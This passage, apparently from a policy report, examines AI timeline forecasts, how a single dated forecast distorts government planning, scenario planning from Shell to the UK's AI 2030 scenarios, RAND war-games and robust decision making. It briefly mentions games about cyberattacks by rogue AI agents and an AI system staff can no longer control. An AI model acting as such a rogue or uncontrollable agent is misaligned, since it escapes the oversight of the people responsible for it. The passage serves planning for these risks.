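By August the group had a new method, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) illustrates with Kokotajlo's estimates. He estimated that AI made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If the present speed-up is instead about 1.04 times, his lower bound, the gain has to grow from 0.04 to 19, which takes nearly nine doublings and gives a date in spring 2030, so uncertainty about this one input can move the forecast by two years.

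Kokotajlo's overall median was earlier than May 2028 because he also used other methods and a fuller model, in which progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the work. His 80% range was January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's was June 2027 to October 2070. The group clarified that these dates assume development goes as fast as technology allows, so a ministry that thinks governments might slow AI down should expect somewhat later dates.

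The sharpest change came on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's assessment of Anthropic to estimate that AI was speeding up the company's progress by a factor of 1.7. All of them now think that an AI able to replace a company's whole research staff will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. In early 2026, Kokotajlo had given only a 27% chance of top-expert AI by 2028.

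The group's separate methods for estimating when the AI researcher would arrive gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Yet ten months after correcting the newspapers, the group again gave a single year in its headline: "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

Some readers who find the evidence strong still think the group went too far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as a baseline when it is only a possibility. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR measured only the automation of AI research. An AI that excels at AI research may still need data from other fields before it matches experts there, and METR's assessment has no evidence on how long that would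 take. This is a good objection to the forecast for white-collar work, but it matters much less for the one about AI researchers.

### What a checkable story is worth

*AI 2027* argues that a detailed story lets other people find out where it is wrong. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the story's numbers with events and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data they raised this to about 75%, and in August to between 70% and 90%. At 65%, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the story, would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, and the result depends on how they average the predictions, but the claim that AI will advance quickly is too vague to grade even this roughly.

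Outsiders also found mistakes in the calculations behind the story. Lifland said that two critics, Peter Johnson and a writer known as titotal, had led him to change the timelines model. One of its curves assumed that the length of tasks AI can complete would double in 4.5 months, and that each later doubling would take 10% less time than the last. These doubling times add up to 45 months (4.5 divided by 0.1), so the curve reaches tasks of infinite length by then, whether AI starts with tasks of 15 minutes or a millionth of a second. Readers can catch such a mistake only if the forecasters publish their numbers.

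A single story also tends to leave out shocks, even when it is carefully written. A writer who always picks the most likely next step never reaches an upheaval, just as an analyst who predicts each year that a regime will survive never predicts its fall. Lifland thought he and his co-authors probably should have included more surprising events. They held back partly because critics could have called each one far-fetched.

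Critics object most to the title of AI 2027. Some readers said at the time that the authors would lose their credibility when 2027 came, and at least one author had preferred "What Superintelligence Looks Like". Lifland told AXRP that the name contributed to people fixating on the date more than the team had expected, and that some were annoyed to learn 2027 wasn't the authors' median. He was also disappointed that few good rival scenarios appeared. In the Forethought essay, Toby Ord makes a similar complaint about naming any year. He says that forecasters may mean the median, but most people hear the moment when they may "start complaining the predicted event hasn't happened yet".

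The critics are right about the title of *AI 2027*, but the case for its story is sound. Everything that made it useful to check was in the text and the published model, so it would have been just as easy to grade under another name.

### Five ways a single forecast distorts a plan

The clearest distortion is that a spread of dates becomes one date. Newspapers did this to *AI 2027*, and dated public statements going back years confirm what its authors believed at the time. It's harder to show that a planner did the same. A labour ministry that wrote "2027" into its retraining plan would have left out two facts from the published forecasts: the lead author thought a later date more likely than not, and his co-author's median was three years later still.

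The press coverage shows a second distortion, in which *readers take a revision as a refutation*. A forecast expressed as probabilities should move as time passes, even if nothing surprising happens. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that top-expert AI will arrive this year, and it doesn't. The forecaster now has to spread the full 100% over the remaining years, so the median moves later, to the old forecast's 55th percentile, even though the year went as the forecaster expected.

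The mistake can last a long time. In October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) still reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034. Both dates were wrong for the change he made in January, and he had since shortened his forecast twice. This was one article on a minor website, so it shows only that the error survived, not how many people believed it.

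A better test of a forecast is whether events happen that it rated very unlikely. In August 2026, even the fastest of the group's model-based forecasts gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress 1.7 times by November. If METR's estimate is about right, that was a serious miss. The strongest evidence against the group's model so far is that it forecast progress that was too slow, the opposite of what the January headlines implied.

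A single forecast can also lead planners to ignore less likely but more harmful trajectories. Suppose the labour ministry's adviser sees a 50% chance of moderate job losses that would lose the region 10 units, a 35% chance of no losses, and a 15% chance of a collapse in office work that would lose it 100. The moderate trajectory contributes 5 to the expected loss, and the collapse contributes 15. A ministry that plans only for the most likely trajectory ignores three-quarters of the expected loss.

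The adviser's 15% may be a guess, but the collapse adds more to the expected loss than the moderate trajectory does at any probability above 5%. Where to spend money is a separate question that depends on what the money can change. A scheme that prevents half the moderate losses saves 2.5 units on average, and one that prevents a fifth of the losses in a collapse saves 3. If no scheme would help much in a collapse, the money should go to the likelier trajectory.

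This distortion has been argued for, but not documented, in AI planning. There is a real example in another field. The analysts who wrote the American estimate of September 1962 discussed missiles in Cuba, then set them aside as unlikely. Some people in AI may be making the opposite mistake. Ord recommends that governments put more effort into early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared then. But he suspects that professionals working on AI risk may be betting on early arrival and neglecting work that helps only if AI takes longer.

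Ord also warns that even a good forecast can distort planning. When experts explain that several timelines are credible, he thinks many government ministers will adopt whichever one they like best. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. Experts also consider it credible that the volcano will stay quiet, so the mayor carries on as though it will. This is a prediction, and Ord gives no example of a minister who has done this.

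The prediction is plausible, partly because of the earlier finding that policymakers give more weight to good news than to bad. It also complicates the obvious fix for a misleading date, which is to give officials a range. A minister who dislikes the cost of retraining can use the range to justify assuming that AI will arrive late, and one who wants a bigger technology budget can use it to justify assuming that AI will arrive early. An adviser can make this harder by asking what would happen under the chosen plan if the minister's preferred timeline turned out to be wrong.

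Finally, *preparation can narrow to one named catastrophe*. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) discusses an Axios report of 9 October 2026 that AI companies were rehearsing "the day after" a major AI disaster. The companies thought it would most likely be a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water, and expected it within 6 to 12 months. According to Axios, they were also "racing to educate members of Congress".

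Lawson, who studies how officials imagine cyberwar, thinks Congress has seen this kind of exercise before. The name "the day after" comes from a 1983 television film about nuclear war. 100 million Americans watched it, and President Reagan wrote in his diary that it helped change his views. In the 1990s the research organisation RAND turned "the day after" into a method for planning exercises. In one RAND scenario, published in 1996, Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Lawson writes that in the actual war with Iran, cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. He argues that such exercises work as marketing aimed at lawmakers, and that journalists then treat the companies' worry as evidence of the threat.

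Lawson accepts that planning for disasters is worthwhile and that some exercises are serious research. His history shows that people have predicted catastrophic cyberattacks for 30 years, which is a reason to doubt anyone who confidently says when one will happen. That record is weaker evidence about AI-driven attacks, because the attackers' tools have changed. A cyberattack may well be the most likely disaster, but rehearsing only for that could still be a mistake.

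The exercises are documented, but the narrowing of preparations is not. The companies may also be rehearsing other disasters, and some preparations help with more than one. A hospital that can run for a week without power or internet is ready for a storm as well as a cyberattack. The same drill would help little against an engineered disease or an AI system that staff could no longer control.

### Developers' dates in official hands

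AI companies give governments their own dated forecasts. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". The next month, in a statement on the governments' AI summit in Paris, he wrote "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and "almost certainly no later than 2030". The second forecast is more useful to a planner because it gives a latest date as well as an early one. But in March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, and gave no latest date.

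Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written before the acceleration of 2026, gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction. It also criticised the forecast as imprecise, tried to restate it in testable terms, and judged that it probably wouldn't come true by early 2027, which is now only months away.

The best-documented official use of such forecasts is a May 2025 speech on the next EU budget by the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, reproduced by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce. Arguing for flexibility, she recalled that negotiators of the current budget had thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said. About 90% of the current budget was committed from the start, and less than 4% was flexible.

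The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked the Commission what the claim was based on. The Commission took about three months to answer, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle big tech* (2025). The Commission cited its staff's professional knowledge, the scientific literature and four named experts. Three of the experts run companies that profit from AI: Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The fourth was Yoshua Bengio, an academic and one of the field's most respected researchers.

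RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reported that in November 2025 more than 70 scientists asked von der Leyen to retract the statement and seek impartial evidence. Their complaint about the sources was fair, because companies that sell AI gain when governments expect a great deal from AI. The forecast has held up better than the scientists expected. Ord notes that by February 2026 a piece in *Nature* was arguing that the best existing systems already counted as artificial general intelligence. But "approach human reasoning" is too vague for anyone to settle whether von der Leyen was right.

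Von der Leyen's argument also didn't depend on the date. She used a forecast for one year to argue that nobody could know what the EU would face next. An official unsure whether AI would approach human reasoning in 2026 or 2050 would have had an even stronger reason to want a flexible budget.

Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, argue that executives' speculation has shaped policy. They point to the AI Continent plan, in which the Commission expects the next generation of models to bring "a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence", and to the EU's goal of tripling its data-centre capacity within five to seven years. They also count about €7 million for the Commission's own AI assistant and nearly €200 million in cloud contracts from 2020 to 2024. Most of this spending is weak evidence of the forecast's influence. The cloud contracts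 came before the speech, and the value of an office assistant doesn't depend on whether general intelligence arrives. The data-centre goal is a better example, but many trajectories short of general intelligence would also require more data centres.

Nobody seems to have documented a budget, law or official risk assessment that clearly rested on a single AI trajectory. One possible case is the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which began in 2022. Ord says the White House considered the danger that the restrictions would push China to build its own chip industry, but that its officials "were focused on shorter timelines". If AI transforms the world by 2028, China will have had little time to catch up, but if this happens in 2035, it will have had 13 years, and the restrictions may have backfired. Ord gives no source for this account, and governments also had military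 reasons for the policy that don't depend on when advanced AI arrives.

The clearest cases involve individuals. In February 2024 Kokotajlo wrote that he expected to need his money within three years, because he thought the chance of advanced AI would reach 50% by about then. Ord hesitated to write his book *The Precipice* because he feared that AI would arrive before the book could matter, and he later thought there was no time to write another. He now thinks he gave this argument too much weight. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, and he puts the chance that AI transforms the world within that time at only about one in five.

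## Scenario planning: several futures, none ranked

Planners who don't want to rely entirely on one date can prepare for several futures instead. The best-known method is *scenario planning*, in which they write a few contrasting scenarios and test a plan against each. The method owes much of its reputation to the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. About a year before the crisis of October 1973, Shell's planners told managers to expect an oil shock.

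### What Shell's planners did

Pierre Wack, the economist who led much of this work, described it in two Harvard Business Review articles. In the first, *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985), he complains that forecasts are usually right, which is "what makes them so dangerous". Forecasters tend to assume that tomorrow will look much like today, so they do well in ordinary years and fail when a large change makes a whole strategy obsolete. In summer 1981, the median prediction of five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. Armstrong and colleagues made much the same complaint about intelligence estimates in 1984.

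From 1965, Shell's planning system covered the next six years and assumed what Wack calls a world of "more of the same". When a dozen of its companies and business sectors looked 15 years ahead, they concluded that the long oversupply of oil would end, spare production capacity would almost vanish, and Gulf producers would be able to limit output and control the market. Shell began to experiment with scenarios in 1971.

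The first attempts failed. Planners in France combined two obvious uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the government's control of the oil market, into four futures. This produced only simplistic strategies that contradicted one another. Shell's top managers then saw another set of four: a continuation of current trends, a tripling of the taxes that producing countries charged, slow economic growth, and a shift to coal and nuclear energy. These scenarios covered a wide range and each was consistent, but the managers couldn't see what to do with them.

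These managers were used to uncertainty, since they regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on drilling. They had geological theory and comparisons with similar sites to guide those decisions, but the scenarios gave them no basis for judgement. A labour minister who receives five AI scenarios without an explanation of what drives them is in the same position.

Wack's remedy was to separate what was uncertain from what he called *predetermined elements*, events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. Anyone who knows that heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges can predict that its effects will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later, and Benares two days after that. McKinsey's *The use and abuse of scenarios* gives a financial example. Sales of American adjustable-rate mortgages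 peaked in 2005 and 2006, and the loans had low rates for the first three years, so a wave of higher payments in 2008 was predictable well in advance.

An AI model that a laboratory has trained but not released is a fairly good equivalent. Its abilities will probably reach call centres within a year or two, even if later research stalls. The trend in METR's measurements depends on research and investment that haven't happened yet, so it is not predetermined, however regular it looks.

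Wack's team looked for predetermined elements of the oil market in the interests of the producing countries. They asked how much oil each country had and how much money its government could usefully spend, and concluded that no country had plenty of both. Indonesia needed money for its large population but lacked Saudi Arabia's reserves. Oil companies wanted Saudi Arabia to pump 20 million barrels a day by 1985, but this would have earned the government more than it could spend, and inflation would have reduced the value of whatever it put in the bank. The team expected Iran's reserves to grow for five years and then shrink, which would make higher prices more attractive to its government than higher output. Meanwhile, American, European and Japanese demand for imported oil was growing faster each year.

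Kent's analysts had also reasoned from a government's interests in 1962, and they were wrong about Cuba. But Wack's team didn't have to read one leader correctly, because several governments had reasons to hold back oil.

In September 1972 the team presented six scenarios to Shell's top managers.

| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| A1 | Oil supplies are disrupted in 1975, and private companies solve the problem |
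| A2 | The same disruption occurs, and governments step in |
| A3 | The same disruption occurs, nobody solves it, and an energy crisis follows |
| B1 | Ten years of low economic growth keep demand within supply |
| B2 | Producers and consumers compromise, and the world muddles through |
| B3 | Oil companies find enough oil to meet all the expected demand |

The team thought the A scenarios much more likely. It wrote the B scenarios to show managers how much would have to go right for business to continue as usual. B3, which the planners called the "three-miracles" scenario, needed large discoveries in every oil region at once, oil-producing countries that were happy to use up their reserves, and no war or surge in demand while the world had no spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff estimated a 30% chance of large enough discoveries in each region. If there were only three regions and success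 in one didn't affect the others, the chance of success in all three would be 0.3^3, or 2.7%, and needing the other two miracles as well would make B3 even less likely.

So the planners behind the most famous example of scenario planning did rank their futures. By 1973 they had dropped the B scenarios. They treated a sharp rise in prices as certain, and its date, its size and governments' responses as uncertain. They also wrote two "phantom" scenarios in which the shock came five or 15 years late, roughly the time needed to bring a new oil facility into service and the time needed to pay for it. They considered these scenarios illusions, but used them to measure *regret*, meaning how much worse off Shell would be for having prepared for a shock that didn't come.

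### How much credit the scenarios deserve

The planners were right about the direction of change, but they expected the disruption in 1975, when oil companies were due to renegotiate prices with the producing countries. It came two years earlier. The planners didn't claim to know how high prices would go. The earlier 15-year study had said that Gulf producers might dominate the market for 10 to 15 years, and oil prices collapsed in 1986, 13 years after the shock.

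Shell warned the governments of the main oil-importing countries, but Wack concluded that they would react only after the event. Inside the company, the planners told exploration managers that they would lose most of their concessions and refinery managers that refining was about to become a low-growth industry. They also argued that the shock would affect each country differently, and Shell gave its national companies more freedom to make their own decisions. In 1981, after the Iran-Iraq war led other companies to stockpile oil, Shell sold its surplus before prices fell.

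But Wack admits that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the scenarios after the 1972 presentations. The crisis came only 13 months later, and a new facility took about five years to bring into service, so managers could have changed little of what Shell had already built. Any large benefit must have come from how quickly they understood the crisis once it began. Wack says the embargo convinced the remaining doubters, but this is hard to measure, and he was assessing his own work.

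According to a popular story, the scenarios lifted Shell from seventh to second place among the big oil companies. Futures Garden's *Scenario Planning* calls this "reportedly" true and adds that scholars dispute the cause. In a 2020 article, the historian Jenny Andersson treats the scenarios largely as a way for Shell to shape how other people pictured the future. Wack's presentations to governments fit that reading. Angela Wilkinson and Roland Kupers, writing in Harvard Business Review (2013), say only that Wack and his colleague Ted Newland had "to some extent envisioned" the decade's crises.

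*How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2026) reports that Shell's later scenarios may have been less farsighted than its earlier ones but had far more effect, because senior leaders took ownership of them. Their support wasn't enough until Shell also trained its staff and redesigned its whole planning system.

### The middle-scenario trap

Wack refused to give managers one most likely future because the world seldom contains enough predetermined elements to support a single forecast, and because he thought managers had a right to know how uncertain their situation was. Shell's planners had also come to see forecasts as "a dangerous substitute for real thinking" when a sharp break was possible.

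However, managers can turn a set of scenarios back into a forecast. *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001), a profile of Wack, reports his warning about scenarios that differ along one dimension, such as low, medium and high growth. Managers pick the middle one if shown three, and split the difference if shown two. They then have a single forecast that the planner did not intend to give and nobody has had to defend.

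The middle scenario also depends on which extremes the planner includes. Suppose an adviser shows the labour ministry scenarios in which the region loses no call-centre jobs, 10,000 jobs and 30,000 jobs. The middle is 10,000. If the adviser drops the first scenario and adds one with 80,000 lost jobs, the middle becomes 30,000, even though the evidence hasn't changed.

Wack advised planners to write no more than four scenarios and ideally three. One should be *surprise-free*, continuing the trends most managers already expect. In his experience this future rarely happens, but managers who see nothing familiar in a set tend to reject all of it. The others should differ from it in kind. For call centres, the second scenario could have firms replacing most staff, and the third could have banks bringing human staff back after a wave of AI fraud. None of the three lies between the other two, so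 a manager has no midpoint to choose. Wack later thought that the 1972 set had far too many scenarios and that each should have had a name that conveyed what drove it.

His warning is based on experience, not an experiment, but it is consistent with research on shoppers. Itamar Simonson showed in 1989 that people often like a product more when it is between two extremes. Choosing a product is different from believing a forecast, though, and the middle of a well-chosen range may be a sensible guess.

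Several sets of AI scenarios make it easy to treat the middle one as the most likely. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models "modest", "substantial" and "extreme" change in the American economy by 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed American adults, and the median answers were consistent with the middle scenario, in which cognitive employment falls by 4%. This doesn't make the middle scenario more likely, because the answers varied widely, and the median of widely spread answers will often land near the middle of a wide range.

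The three British trajectories, "slowed", "continued" and "taken off", have the same structure, and the middle one also sounds like the default. A reader who picks it because trends usually continue may also misread it. In that trajectory, AI can complete tasks of a month or longer by 2030, but METR's trend, if extended, reaches month-long software tasks in 2027 or 2028. The Government Office for Science cautions that its more capable scenarios don't simply extend any one benchmark.

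The OECD's four ordered classes have no exact middle, but a reader can still settle between "slows" and "continues". The British set protects better against this because its middle trajectory contains two very different scenarios, one with many new jobs and one with mass displacement. A department loses that protection if it uses the three trajectories on their own, which an annex to the report suggests as an option.

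### From 32 futures to five

The Government Office for Science quickly built its first set of AI scenarios in 2023, with contributions from over 70 experts, to inform the international AI Safety Summit that November. The team began with five uncertain factors (capability, access, safety, use and cooperation), close to the six in the 2026 set. For each factor they described two plausible extremes in 2030, which gives 2^5, or 32, combinations.

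The team then used *morphological analysis*, a method for finding which combinations of many factors make sense together. They compared each extreme with every other and removed the combinations that were implausible or contradictory. Ten extremes form 40 pairs, excluding opposite ends of the same factor, and an impossible pair rules out all eight combinations that contain it. Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) scores the final five from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

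| Factor | AI Disappoints | AI "Wild West" | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Unpredictable Advanced AI | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Access | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Safety | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Cooperation | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The experts voted for variety and usefulness, so the number of scenarios with some feature doesn't show how likely it is. Three of the five scenarios have very capable AI, for example, but this doesn't mean the experts saw a 60% chance of it. The low cooperation scores partly reflect the team's decision to leave out any largely favourable future so that every scenario would contain difficult policy problems.

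The 2026 update has six uncertainties. Reviewers' comments led the team to separate job losses from adoption, since firms can use AI widely without replacing many workers. Six uncertainties with two extremes each would allow 64 combinations, but the team describes its new scenarios as an update of the old set. It rewrote all the scenarios and added one with entirely new themes, Augmented Growth, to better balance risks and opportunities.

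The update also dropped the combination of high capability and low use. In the 2023 set, Unpredictable Advanced AI has the highest capability score but a use score of only 2. In the 2026 set, every scenario with capability at the middle of the scale or higher has an adoption score of 4 or 5. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that very capable AI could coexist with low adoption, for instance if the law or public distrust holds firms back, and that fewer people might then lose their jobs. That future is important for the labour ministry.

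Both sets leave out any response by the British government, so that officials can see how a new policy would perform in a future that doesn't already contain it. Other governments can still act, and in Augmented Growth allied countries agree on safety standards. It is odd to ask which scenario is most likely, because each one assumes that the British government does nothing new about AI until 2030, which the 2023 report itself calls implausible. Someone could still estimate the chances on that assumption, but those estimates wouldn't be a forecast of what will happen.

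One scenario can also turn into another. A sudden breakthrough might follow slow progress in the 2030s, and the Government Office for Science notes that it could catch institutions unprepared. A ministry that treated Slow Burn as a safe ending would miss this risk.

### What departments do with scenarios

The Government Office for Science recommends three exercises. In *stress testing*, officials check how a policy performs in each scenario. In *backcasting*, they choose the future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead to it. In the third, they ask how an unexpected shock, including the failure of something they had taken for granted, would affect a policy. The Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) also lists six questions for departments, including what they would need to measure to know which future is arriving.

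Stress testing can expose a bad plan even if nobody assigns probabilities to the scenarios. Suppose the labour ministry wants to retrain call-centre staff as bookkeepers. In Slow Burn, accountancy is one of the sectors that AI affects most. In Transformation Economy and Take-Off, AI does most work that people can do remotely, and only half of the displaced workers find new jobs. Even in Augmented Growth, AI displaces many repetitive roles. The plan looks weak in at least four of the five scenarios, so the minister can reject it without knowing which scenario is most likely. Choosing between two plans that each do well in some scenarios is much harder.

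The best-documented use is by Britain's Department of Health and Social Care, described in a case study in the 2026 report. The department treated advanced AI as a given and asked how the health system would deploy and govern it. It chose three of the five scenarios (Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off) and extended each further into the future. It then examined the effects on patients, staff, care and fairness. It also interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry to test whether the scenarios were credible.

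The department left out both slow scenarios, which in effect ranked them below the rest for its purposes. That makes sense for finding out where advanced AI would strain the health system. The remaining scenarios would be a poor basis for a large purchase of AI services, because none would show the cost of buying too early. The case study describes how the department built its scenarios but not which policies it changed as a result.

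The Government Office for Science says that departments across government have used its scenarios, but gives few other details. In Canada, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day exercise in spring 2025, according to *AI National Security Scenarios* by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian research institute. The exercise shows that officials are interested in the method, but not that it changed any decision.

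Companies often fail to take this last step. A strategy+business profile of Wack notes that most firms that write scenarios, including Shell, struggle to base decisions on them. Schoemaker and Phadnis describe a large American transport company whose senior managers had lively discussions about the future of electric trucks but were reluctant to present their scenarios to the company's top executives. One engineer, quoted in a version of their article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, feared that the scenarios "may come across as fiction". At a city water utility, most operational managers didn't know what to do with the planners' scenarios.

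### Experiments on scenario exercises

Most claims for scenario planning rest on cases like Shell's, but a few researchers have tested it more directly. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker reported experiments in which business students gave ranges they felt confident would contain the true value of an uncertain quantity. They generally gave wider ranges after working with scenarios, which is normally an improvement because people's ranges are usually too narrow. *Scenario Planning*, Schoemaker's guide for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review, presents the method partly as a remedy for overconfidence.

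Schoemaker argues that scenarios use one bias to correct another. Tversky and Kahneman found that a vivid causal story makes an outcome seem more probable than it should. If managers have been ignoring that outcome, the exaggeration can bring their estimate closer to the truth. But a range can be too wide to be useful. A range from no job losses to the loss of every job is certain to include the true figure, but it doesn't help a ministry plan. The students' ranges are also only answers to questions after an exercise, so they don't show what people would do with a budget.

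In 2015 Shardul Phadnis, Chris Caplice, Yossi Sheffi and Mahender Singh reported three field experiments in which professionals judged long-term investments. Using several scenarios didn't make these experts less confident overall. They judged an investment more or less favourably depending on how well it did in the scenario they had just considered, and they came to prefer more flexible options. The preference for flexibility supports the method, since a planner who can't tell which future is coming has good reason to keep options open. But because the experts' judgements shifted with the scenario, whoever chooses the scenarios can influence the decision. An official who has just studied Take-Off will probably look more kindly on a new power line for data centres than one who has just studied Slow Burn.

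Philip Tetlock described a further problem in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He asked experts to judge the probabilities of possible futures for countries such as Canada and Japan, and then had them imagine in more detail how each future might come about. The more ways they imagined, the higher their probabilities rose, until the probabilities of mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100%. Experts who were open to many points of view were more prone to this than those committed to one big idea, because their open-mindedness made it easier to find each story plausible.

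The same thing could happen with AI trajectories. Suppose an official gives a 25% chance that progress slows, 50% that it continues and 25% that it accelerates. The official then reads two detailed stories about each trajectory and gives 20% to each story of slowing, 30% to each story of continuing and 20% to each story of acceleration. Each number seems reasonable on its own, but they add up to 140%. Dividing each by 1.4 to bring the total back to 100% makes the chances of slowing, continuing and accelerating about 29%, 43% and 29%. The official now gives the two outer trajectories a higher probability and the middle one a lower probability, despite having learned nothing new about AI.

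Schoemaker's and Tetlock's results are consistent. Imagining more futures makes people take neglected outcomes more seriously, which helps overconfident people but harms others. The Canadian intelligence analysts described earlier were, if anything, underconfident, so a scenario exercise might well have made their probabilities worse. A planner who wants both scenarios and probabilities can reduce this risk by writing down the probabilities first and checking after the exercise that they still add up to 100%.

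### Rehearsing a future

People can also act out their response to a single scenario in a game. RAND runs such games about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The games run on a platform called Infinite Potential and follow RAND's older "Day After" format. In October 2025, Girven, a member of RAND's team, described the aim as "not prediction but preparedness" and wrote that the team had run 52 games on nine scenarios.

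*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which 10 to 16 invited players meet for two hours, with no preparation. They face a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world otherwise much like today's. An expert briefs them, a facilitator leads the discussion, and they recommend a response. In the second turn the crisis changes direction, usually for the worse, and they have to reconsider. Notetakers record which questions the players' decisions depended on, which tools they wished they had, and which plans they thought someone should have written in advance.

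*Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) reports on 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026 by people from government, companies and civil society groups. The games used two scenarios, one about an economic crisis and one about business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers very quickly and overwhelm existing safety nets. The report concludes that such disruption could outpace every tool the government now has.

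That agreement is useful evidence about the tools. If experienced officials repeatedly look for a way to support millions of newly unemployed people and can't find one, the gap is probably real. The agreement is much weaker evidence about how likely mass unemployment is, because all twenty-six groups started from a scenario in which AI was already disrupting the economy.

The players also may not represent the people who would make decisions in a real crisis. RAND invites them for their experience and knowledge, but in four earlier games about a cyberattack by rogue AI agents, 33 of the 50 players were analysts and only 17 were current or former government officials. The researchers adjusted the scenario slightly between those games, which makes the results harder to compare. They have left looking for trends across many games and judging which policies are best for later work.

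Each game also covers only one future, so a ministry that played only the economic crisis could prepare too narrowly, as Lawson feared for rehearsals of a cyberattack. The cyberattack games suggest one way to avoid this. Players preferred different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and some of those responses ruled out others. So they also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. The labour ministry could likewise play a sudden wave of layoffs and then a slow decline in hiring, and note which preparations its staff asked for both times. Staff might ask for a faster system for processing benefit claims in only one game, but they would probably ask in both for better monthly data on who is losing work.

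## Robust decision making: choosing a plan before settling the odds

Scenarios can expose a bad plan, but they don't help a planner choose between a plan that does well if AI advances quickly and one that does well if it doesn't. Planners then usually turn to probabilities and resume arguing over forecasts.

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Lempert, Popper and Bankes describe *robust decision making*, a method they developed at RAND for comparing plans before settling how likely each future is. They look for a *robust plan*, which does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, even if it isn't the best plan in any of them.

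### How the method works

Analysts usually agree on a forecast and then look for the plan that suits it best. If the people involved can't agree on the forecast, they never get to choosing a plan. If they do agree, the plan may fail if the forecast is wrong.

In robust decision making, analysts start with some candidate plans. They write down the actions a government could take, the uncertainties it can't control, the measures different people would use to judge the result, and the relationships among these, usually in a computer model. For a government deciding whether to set up an AI regulator, the actions might be how many inspectors to hire and when. The main uncertainty would be the pace of AI progress. The finance ministry might judge the result by money spent, and a safety agency by harm prevented.

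The analysts then run every plan through a large number of futures, from hundreds to millions, and look for futures where it does badly. If an official claims that a small regulator will keep harm low whatever happens, the analysts can search for a future in which it doesn't. The longer they search without finding one, the more believable the claim becomes.

If they do find failures, they look for what the failing futures have in common, a step called *scenario discovery*. In 1,000 runs of the small-regulator plan, for example, 200 might end in serious harm. An algorithm might find that 140 of those 200 have both fast AI progress and rapid adoption by banks, and that only 40 other runs have both. That combination appears in 70% of the failures, and 78% of the runs that have it end in serious harm. The government has a scenario that matters for its decision, and it didn't have to guess in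 advance which scenarios to write.

Next, the analysts revise the plan for that scenario and run it again. *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* (2006) describes this as a repeated cycle of proposing plans, finding the clusters of futures in which they fail, and weighing the cost of protecting against those failures.

The analysts ask about probabilities only near the end, when they have a few plans left and a few conditions that affect the choice between them. They ask how likely those conditions would have to be to change the choice. People who disagree about the exact probability may still agree on whether it is above or below that level.

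Lempert and colleagues think it is safer to include too many futures than too few. If an implausible future affects the choice of plan, analysts can examine it and drop it, but they can't find a weakness that appears only in a future they left out. The British scenario set is too narrow by this standard because it has no scenario in which AI progress stalls.

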